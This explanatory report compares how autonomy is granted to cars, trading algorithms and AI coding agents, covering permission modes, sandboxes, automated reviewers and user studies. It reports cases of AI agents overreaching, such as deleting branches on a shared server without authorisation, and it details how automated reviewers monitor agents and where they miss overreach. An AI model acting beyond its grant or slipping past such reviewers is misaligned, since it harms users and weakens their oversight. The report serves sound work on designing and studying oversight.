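# Granting Autonomy to AI Systems: By Task or by Domain, and Who Raises the Level

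## What granting autonomy means in cars, markets and software

Granting autonomy to a machine means permitting it to act without asking a person first. Drivers do this when they switch on a feature that steers for them, and investors do it when they hand a large share order to a trading program. More recently, programmers have begun doing so with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

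Every such permission, or grant, sets a scope and a level. The scope is which actions the machine may take, where, how large they can be and for how long. The level is how much the machine does within that scope before a person gets involved. People call an increase in either "more autonomy", but the risks differ. Widening the scope can put the machine in conditions that nobody has checked, and raising the level removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

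### Cars

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the usual scale for driving automation in its voluntary standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale's six levels differ in what the human still has to do.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who steps in when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
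| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | System | A person, when prompted |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | System | System |
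| 5 | Full Driving Automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The main change comes between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, the person has to watch the road, even with idle hands and feet. From Level 3, the system monitors the surroundings, as the older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* makes explicit. Level 3 is awkward because the driver may look away but must take the wheel when the system prompts them. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* calls this role the "fallback-ready user". If the driver doesn't respond, the car may simply stop in its lane. A Level 4 feature has to reach a safe state without anyone's help, even after a complete loss of power.

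Levels apply to features, so one car can run at Level 2 for part of a trip and at Level 3 for another. They also describe the role the designers expect a person to play, even if the person does something else. For example, SAE International still classifies adaptive cruise control as Level 1 when the driver ignores the road. The official level can therefore understate how much the machine does unsupervised.

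The car industry calls a feature's scope its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is built to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes this as when and where the feature is designed to function. If a carmaker reworks a Level 3 feature for dry freeways so that it can also cope with rain, the scope grows but the level stays the same, because the person in the driver's seat has the same job as before. If the carmaker instead upgrades a Level 2 feature for dry freeways to Level 3, the conditions stay the same, but the driver may stop watching the road.

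### Markets

A trading algorithm is a program that takes one order, usually with some parameters, and turns it into many, setting the price, size and timing of each. The CAT NMS Plan (2021) uses this definition for the audit trail of US share orders.

Say a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of one company by the end of the day. A single order of that size would push the price up against the fund, so the fund picks an algorithm called VWAP, for volume-weighted average price, which spreads the purchase over the day roughly in line with everyone else's trading. Barclays' *FAQs* (2026) describe what happens next inside that bank's system:

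1. A scheduler combines the client's instructions with a forecast of trading volume. It sets how many shares to buy in the coming period and whether to run ahead of the schedule or behind it.
2. An order-placement component adds a short-term price forecast and works out quantities and prices.
3. A router picks the venues, meaning the exchanges and private trading systems where the orders will go.

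The router may first probe for hidden orders at good prices, then take what other traders openly offer, then leave an order on an exchange and wait. It can move shares between venues when an order fills, a minimum time has passed or the market changes, and no person approves any of these steps.

Instead, people choose the algorithm, and that choice has legal weight. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*, guidance from the US markets regulator, treats a broker who picks the strategy or how urgently to trade as exercising discretion. Traders can then make the algorithm more or less aggressive within certain boundaries (New York Fed, 2015). Automatic checks also run before an order goes out. Instinet's *electronic trading information pack* lists limits on an order's value, price and quantity, among other things. Instinet's clients can choose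 whether a suspicious order is rejected, paused or sent to a human trading desk.

If the fund raises its limit on order value from $10 million to $50 million, it widens the scope of the grant without changing anyone's job. The level of autonomy rises when the fund's trader stops releasing each slice of the order by hand and lets the algorithm do it, even if the limit and the shares being traded stay the same.

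### Software

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The program around the model executes the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. The model can't execute anything by itself, so it is always possible to place a control between the request and its execution.

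The simplest control is the permission prompt, which stops the agent until a person approves or refuses one action. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent can read project files freely, but most shell commands, file edits and web requests need approval. In one sample prompt, the agent proposes to run a project's tests. The user can refuse, approve, approve and not be asked again about that test command, or approve and switch to "auto mode". Choosing "don't ask again" widens the scope of the agent's autonomy, because it can then run that command in that project without asking, in this session and all later ones. Auto mode raises the level, because a second AI model then reviews actions in the user's place. These decisions are quite different, but they appear in the same menu, when the user mostly wants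 the tests to run.

A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files an agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the operating system enforces this boundary, which covers both the agent's own file edits and every program it starts. Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox doesn't depend on a person staying attentive. But it does need upkeep. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

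The automated reviewer is the newest of these parts. It is a separate model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as an agent with the narrow job of deciding whether a "boundary-crossing action should run". Anthropic's version first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons about the case. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring a human back in.

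Codex is the clearest software example because it has separate settings for scope and level. According to OpenAI, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. A user can widen the scope by giving the sandbox network access without changing the approval policy. Sending approval requests to the reviewer agent raises the level if the sandbox stays the same, and this takes one line in the configuration file.

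### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents in general by the role the human user plays, much as SAE did for cars. The "user" can also be another AI, if it made the original request. The paper illustrates all five levels with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same throughout.

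At the first level, the user is an operator who does the research, while the agent suggests a search query or summarizes a report on demand. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads. It asks which literature to explore further and takes comments, but the user may not be able to take control directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off, for example at a login screen or before a consequential action. The last role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is the observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

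Other papers also use these roles, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk. An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, also has a consultant and a collaborator, but in that scale the AI plays both roles and they come in the opposite order.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which in practice depends on the agent's tools and is close to what this report calls scope.

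Developers can always lower a strong agent's autonomy by making it stop and ask, but they are less free to raise it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that people have fewer chances to correct errors at high autonomy, so the agent will only be reliable if its reach stays within what the model can handle alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a way to measure autonomy that also depends on capability. Testers first run the agent with no help and assign it the top level if it passes the benchmark; otherwise they add human involvement step by step until it does. This measures how much help an agent needs, not how often its designers make it ask. It seems likely that capability limits how much autonomy is wise and that somebody still chooses a level below that limit.

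### How autonomy grows

People can accept a level of autonomy without noticing the choice, for example through a product's default settings. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. Users who changed no settings got a higher level of autonomy. Similarly, under Barclays' terms, a trading client who has received its order-handling settings, asks for no changes and keeps trading has consented to them.

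Users can also grant autonomy out of habit. A programmer who has approved the same sort of prompt a hundred times stops reading such prompts, and the agent is then in effect acting alone, even though its settings still require it to ask first. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although many of those commands are surely harmless and should be approved.

Most people who talk about granting autonomy mean explicit authorization, in which someone with the authority to allow more autonomy decides to do so. The pension fund's higher order limit is an example, provided that someone at the fund considered and approved the change.

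A system's autonomy can also grow without any human decision, when the system overreaches. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, which nobody had authorized it to do. The user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The agent was apparently trying to be helpful, which makes this kind of overreach harder to spot than sabotage.

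### Withdrawing a grant and undoing an action

Most of these grants are easy to withdraw. A Claude Code user can change the mode of a running session at any time, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and a driver can switch off a Level 2 feature at once. But withdrawing a permission only affects what the machine does next, so even a brief trial of a higher level can do lasting harm. If the agent has already deleted the company's customer database, a return to Manual mode will stop the next command but won't restore the data.

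Safin and Balta distinguish an action's reversibility from the level of autonomy, which determines whether a person must approve the action. Reversibility depends on how the tool works and what undoing the action would cost, and human approval changes neither. Their scale of agency therefore places drafts and pending records one step below payments and final filings. A caseworker can still amend a case note that an agent has left pending, but reversing a filing that the agent has submitted takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

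Claude Code's designers make a similar distinction. In auto mode, the agent can edit most files inside the project without a review because, Anthropic explains, people can inspect the changes through version control. By default, no mode automatically approves commands that the program recognizes as deleting critical directories, but users can turn off the approval prompt for these commands in the mode that skips nearly every other check.

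The effects of granting autonomy are harder to reverse in markets. A pension fund can halt its trading algorithm at eleven in the morning, but it still owns the shares the algorithm has bought. Selling them requires another trade, and the price may have changed.

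## Choosing what a grant covers: an action, a task or a domain

Stopping a machine doesn't undo what it has already done, so it matters how much a person permits at the start. The narrowest grant covers a single action, such as running one command once. A task grant covers one job and ends when the job does, such as buying 200,000 shares of a company today. A domain grant is a standing permission for every job of one kind or in one setting, such as all freeway driving. A grant can also cover a class of action, which falls between a task and a domain, such as anything that reads files without changing them.

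A person who approves each action sees exactly what is about to happen, but is interrupted every time and can rarely tell from one command where the work is heading. Approving a task takes one decision about a purpose the person understands, but it leaves the AI system to choose steps that nobody listed. Approving a whole domain takes the least attention, and it is the only workable option when there is no time to ask, as when the system is driving in traffic. It also takes the most foresight, because the person must anticipate everything that could come up.

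### Drive Pilot's domain in California

Drive Pilot is a Level 3, or "eyes-off", feature from Mercedes-Benz. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved it in June 2023. The table combines the conditions the DMV currently lists (California DMV, 2026) with the exclusions it announced when it approved the feature (California DMV, 2023).

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
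|---|---|---|
| Road | Freeways and highways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego; Interstate 5; Interstate 15 from the Los Angeles area to Nevada | City and county streets, construction zones |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | Anything faster |
| Weather | Sufficient for the system to work | Heavy rain, fog, smoke or dust; snowstorms; flooded roads |
| Time | Daytime | Night |

All of these conditions have to hold at once. Drive Pilot may drive in a Los Angeles traffic jam moving at 25 mph at eight on a clear morning. If the jam clears and traffic speeds up to 60 mph, the car is about to leave its domain and the driver has to take the wheel, even though the road, the weather and the hour are the same. Roadworks, dusk or an exit ramp would have the same effect. On a freeway, the 40 mph limit and the daylight requirement more or less restrict the system to daytime traffic jams.

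Mercedes-Benz describes the domain and the DMV approves it. The driver has no say in it and can only switch the feature on, after watching a mandatory video. Rules proposed by the California DMV (2025) would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed domain. The limit would then be built into the car, and a user could not extend it.

A domain this narrow is easier to check, but it may not be worth much to the buyer. S&P Global (2026) describes eyes-off systems priced at €6,000 to €7,000 that kept deactivating and disappointed customers. BMW is dropping its version from the 7 Series this year, and its research chief, Joachim Post, said in March that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. Mercedes-Benz has also left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in the United States. WardsAuto reports that buyers will get a driver-assistance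 system instead, while the company works on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. So one response to a domain that was too narrow was to lower the level of autonomy and make the driver watch the road again.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, instead chose a broad domain. Its intended domain includes all times of day and night, though Waymo (2026) reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times. The company can therefore use less than its full permission. But a broad domain also includes difficult situations. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California freeways in November 2026 over repeated incursions into construction zones.

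### One order or a whole account

For decades, brokers have had a rule about the difference between a task and a domain. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, sets it out in *3260. Discretionary Accounts*.

Suppose a customer tells a broker to buy 1,000 shares of one company and leaves only the time and price to the broker's judgment. The order is for "a definite amount of a specified security", in the rule's words, so the broker needs no prior written authorization. The discretion lasts only until the end of the business day on which the customer gave it, unless the customer extends it with a specific written instruction, signed and dated.

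If the broker may also choose what to buy or how much, the customer must first authorize a named person or people in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A designated person at the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's finances.

The one-day limit doesn't apply to an institutional account with a valid good-till-cancelled order on a "not-held" basis, which lets the broker use judgment about time and price until the client cancels. The pension fund with 200,000 shares to buy could therefore let the purchase run for several days. Presumably a fund, unlike some private customers, has staff who will remember the order the following week.

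The broker's rule has two strengths that software often lacks. The small grant expires on its own, and the large one takes enough effort that a customer is unlikely to give it by accident.

### From one command to a whole session

Claude Code offers grants of nearly every scope. The narrowest is a plain "Yes" to a permission prompt, which approves one action. The user can attach a comment, but according to Anthropic the agent gets it only after the approved action has run. If a programmer answers "yes, but only on my machine", the condition therefore can't limit that action.

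The next step is "don't ask again", which lasts until the session ends for file edits, but is permanent for a shell command or for fetching pages from a particular site. A user can grant these permanent permissions with one keystroke, whereas a brokerage customer would have to sign to extend a broker's price discretion to the next morning. Anthropic limits such grants by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything it would allow.

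Users can also write allow rules by hand, and these often permit much more than they appear to. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules covering interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule allowing Python permits almost anything the user's account can do. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on.

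The last kind of grant is a mode that covers a whole session, though some of these modes are quite restrictive. One lets the agent edit files in the project folder and run a few common commands there, including ones that move and delete files. Another blocks everything the user hasn't approved in advance, which suits automated jobs with nobody present to answer requests. The most permissive mode skips nearly all checks. Anthropic lets users combine any of these with deny rules, which block an action in every mode, so a programmer can grant autonomy for a whole session and still forbid one or two actions.

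In auto mode, users can also clear many blocks by telling the agent what it may do, but these grants are narrow by design. Saying "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. The user also has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one push. Limits stated in conversation are less reliable than deny rules. The reviewer treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction, unlike a deny rule, can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space.

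### What economics says about a ceiling

Economists have a formal version of this choice. A principal, the person who delegates, must decide how much freedom to give an agent who knows more about the right decision but wants something slightly different. Holmström (1977) set up the problem and solved a simple case, which *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) uses as its running example.

Suppose a manager lets an agent decide how much to spend on computing for each job. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, or 0 to 1 in thousands of dollars. The agent knows the right amount but always prefers to spend *b* more, where *b* is 0.1, or $100. The manager's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

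If the manager doesn't delegate, her best choice is to spend 0.5 on every job, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the agent decide how much to spend, it spends 0.1 too much on every job and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Delegating removes most of the loss, even though the agent overspends every time.

She can do slightly better by setting a ceiling, *c*. The ceiling only affects jobs on which the agent would like to spend more than *c*, which are those whose right amount is above *c* − *b*. The agent spends exactly *c* on each of these jobs, so *c* should equal their average right amount, which is halfway between *c* − *b* and 1. Solving *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2 gives *c* = 1 − *b*, or 0.9.

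With that ceiling, the agent still overspends by 0.1 on the 80% of jobs that need less than $800. On the other 20% it spends $900, which is sometimes a little too much and sometimes a little too little. The average loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087. The ceiling matters much more when the agent's preferences are further from the manager's:

| Agent's bias *b* | Loss with no delegation | Loss with a free hand | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
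|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, unrestricted delegation is worse than not delegating, while a grant with a ceiling is clearly better than either. At 0.5, delegation no longer helps. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) studied a more general version and found that it is best to let the agent choose freely within a range when the two sides' preferences are close enough. They assume that the principal can't commit to payments that depend on the outcome, which fits AI agents well enough, since they aren't paid for results.

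Several other assumptions don't suit AI agents, including that the manager knows the bias *b* and that *b* never changes. Nobody has such a number for a coding agent, whose mistakes don't all go in one direction. Even within economics, the answer can change when the bias isn't constant. Ball and Gao cite a result that if the bias varies strongly with circumstances, it can be best to offer the agent just two options and nothing in between.

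The agent also has to know the right answer. An AI agent often knows less than the user about what the user wants, as when an agent told to clean up old branches couldn't tell whether that included the shared server. In Ball and Gao's own model, the agent doesn't know at first what a job needs and has to make an effort to find out. The best grant may then exclude a range of amounts in the middle. An agent that hasn't looked into a job would guess $600, the average need plus its usual extra $100. If the manager forbids amounts around $600, guessing becomes less attractive, so the agent has a reason to find out what the job needs. A small bias can even help the manager, because she can forbid the agent's preferred guess while still allowing her own. It's doubtful that this carries over to language models, since it depends on an agent that dislikes effort and weighs it against the choices it's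 allowed.

The assumption about losses is probably the most serious problem. In the model, decisions lie along a line, small errors do almost no harm, and the largest possible error is modest. That fits overspending by $100, but not deleting a customer database. The model also assumes that the agent can't leave the permitted range or stop and ask. A ceiling is still a good idea for quantities such as order value or spending, but no one can use the formula to decide how many shell commands to allow.

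### When users write their own rules

Coding agents offer steps between approving everything and approving nothing, but other agents offer fewer options in between. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

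ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". Codex let users turn its reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

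None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner examined met all three of their criteria: demanding little of the user, defining rules formally and enforcing them predictably. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission, and two of those only between sessions. The commercial agents were generally better at this, although Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, didn't let users withdraw access to a folder during a session.

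Standing rules in plain language seem like a sensible solution because the user can decide once whether an agent may spend money, for example, instead of judging every purchase. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea on 113 people who didn't work in software.

Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included dealing with email and making an airport trip. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them. They were calling the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

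The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

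| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than any other group. After statistical adjustment, they were 20.1 percentage points behind the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They were also 14.5 points behind the automated-review group, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. It is also weak evidence about products in which the reviewer itself blocks actions, because Yan's reviewing model never refused anything. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the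 time saved was too small to be sure of.

The immediate reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which left each decision to the participant. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach back to the participants as prompts, and the participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases ran automatically under "allow" rules.

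This doesn't explain why people who had written rules said yes so much more often. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the other group did. So the rules themselves did little harm, and nearly all of the difference came from how people answered the prompts. People who had written rules approved each of the seven actions more often, including reading private messages (74% against 35%).

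Selection may be part of the explanation, because people who strongly objected to an agent reading their messages could choose "never" and so wouldn't have seen a prompt about it, while those who did see one were more relaxed to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it, because the share of overreach blocked includes what the "never" rules blocked and is still the lowest. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since these participants saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Perhaps a person who has asked to be consulted takes the prompt as a sign that the safeguard is working, and relaxes. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess. But participants weren't simply acting on settled views. In 56 cases, they saw a prompt for an action they had said before the session that the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

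Yan's groups differed in who made the rule, when they decided and how broad the decision was, so the study compares whole permission systems and can't isolate the effect of letting users write rules. The categories were also too coarse to allow a $15 purchase but not a $500 one, so "ask" was the reasonable answer for someone who wanted that distinction. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was, if anything, larger among those assigned at random.

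Yan's experiment shows that standing rules let more unrequested actions through, but not that they cause more harm. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant was glad to have it. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport, which many travelers would probably welcome. The experiment also put nobody's money or messages at risk.

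### Approving a plan

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole task than a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of single permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, which the user can compare with what they wanted, while a prompt shows only one command out of dozens.

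The gap is less impressive than it looks, since most single commands should be approved. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably edits. A programmer who asks for a different database, for example, may not have noticed anything dangerous. Still, even an edit shows that somebody read the plan, while the 3% figure doesn't establish that anybody was reading.

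A plan also leaves things out. If it had listed "clean up old branches" as step four, the user would have approved that step and the agent could still have deleted branches on the shared server. A user reviewing a plan is much more likely to catch a wrong purpose or a bad approach than a bad command. Approving a plan in Claude Code also switches the session to another mode, usually auto mode if the user takes the first option. The new mode applies to whatever happens next in the session, so the grant covers more than the task the user reviewed.

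### Sorting actions by consequence

A middle unit might fix this. Whoever sets the limits could sort actions by their effects, let the agent read and draft freely, and leave payments, publication and permanent deletion to a person. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call such a region of pre-approved action a "delegation envelope". For example, an agent may draft a message but not send it, or hold an airline fare but not buy the ticket. Under their proposal, the more severe the action, the more certain the system must be that the action is authorized. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally.

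Basing grants on consequences is attractive because people care about consequences and can understand them without knowing the tools. Someone who has never heard of a shell command knows what it means to delete a file. This approach also focuses attention where mistakes are hardest to reverse. Anthropic designed its automated reviewer in a similar way, to look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

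Yan's experiment is the best available test of whether ordinary users can set such limits, and the result is discouraging. Three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted them well. Narrower categories, based on the recipient or the amount, might help. In the fourth category, private information, every action in the simulated day was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know which actions would come up, and "ask" presumably seemed the careful answer.

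Software also has to put each action into the right class, which is hard. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and input format. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, it matched the full set of human labels 69% of the time and the main label 90%. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The classifier was sometimes confident in wrong answers, and on difficult tools its answers could change between runs.

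It also sorted tools, although a tool's consequences often depend on how someone uses it. A shell can list files or erase a disk. Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one is a leak. Anthropic handles this with a long list of specific cases. For example, its reviewer normally lets the agent push code to the project's own repository, but checks more closely if the branch name suggests that the push would publish the code. Such a list is more accurate than four broad categories, but few users could write one or would want to read it.

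Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but never both in the same transaction. A rule applied to one action at a time would allow both, so limits of this kind have to cover the whole sequence of actions that makes up the task.

The middle unit therefore looks better as a limit within a task grant than as a separate grant. In Armesto and Kolb's main example, a company asks an agent to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can hold a fare and draft a message, but it has to ask before going over the limit or changing an international itinerary. The company sets these limits in advance, when no one is rushed, and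 the employee only has to decide whether the trip needs rebooking.

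## Setting the starting level: product defaults

Few users set limits before they start work. Until they do, the vendor's default setting determines what the AI system may do without asking.

In experiments on other kinds of choices, people often keep the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Roughly, if half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, about three-quarters end up with it when it is preselected. The results varied a lot, and in two of the studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

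People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. They may also read a default as advice from someone who knows more, or be reluctant to give it up because they see it as something they already have. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people could take them as advice or as the status quo.

None of these studies involved AI agents, and programmers change settings more readily than most people. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all checks, which users have to enable themselves. People have a reason to change a default that requires frequent approvals, but little reason to change auto mode, which rarely interrupts them. They are therefore likely to keep a permissive default longer than a cautious one.

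### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this default as "purposefully conservative" and safe, but said it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, at first only on its Team plan. Programmers had to enable it and then select it, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

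The August 14 default change applied to the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider kept the old default for the time being, so that administrators could review the change. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team. By late November, it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, for users with a recent version. Auto mode went from an opt-in preview to a near-universal default in eight months.

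Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead and displayed a one-time notice at the top of the first terminal session that the new default put into auto mode. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it and saw a one-time prompt in Claude Code offering to switch. Administrators could set a default for their whole organization or remove auto mode. Anthropic also prevents a project's shared settings file from starting a session in auto mode, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't raise the level of autonomy.

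An earlier change came with much less notice. On July 1, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which the agent would ask the user a question, wait 60 seconds and then decide for itself if no answer came. Alders (2026) reports in *Claude Code* that this happened in one of his own sessions, and he had Claude do most of the research into it. The release notes didn't mention the new behavior, and users learned how to turn it off from a comment on a bug report. Anthropic reversed the change on July 3.

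### What the reviewer checks

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence, according to Anthropic:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule stops the action, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets it through.
2. File reads and edits inside the project folder mostly run without a review. The exceptions include edits to protected files, such as the agent's own configuration.
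3. Everything else goes to the reviewer's fast filter, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.
4. Actions that the filter flags get the slower look, which uses the same material. It can clear an action that the filter would have stopped, but it never sees the ones that the filter let through.

The reviewer checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorized. Anthropic designed it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to change anything. The reviewer also treats a chain of commands as one action and considers any script the agent wrote earlier, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous step inside a harmless-looking one.

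The reviewer also reads the project's standing instructions, but not the results of the agent's tool calls. Those results can include web pages and files with prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack an agent. Withholding the results keeps these instructions from influencing the reviewer. A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injections and warns the agent about them.

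The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has partly fixed this. Claude Code now checks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and tells the reviewer what it found.

Anthropic also changes the reviewer's rules between versions. In March, the reviewer blocked agents from pushing code straight to a project's main branch, but since July it has normally allowed this. Other updates added blocks, such as one on disabling a test that guards a security feature. The agent's autonomy can therefore change even if the user stays in the same mode and never edits a rule. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

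### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March. The harmless actions came from its employees' real work. The overreach cases were also real, while the data leaks were simulated.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreach missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

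The slower check reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because each case came from a session where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

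In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treats this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hadn't found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the checks and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort.

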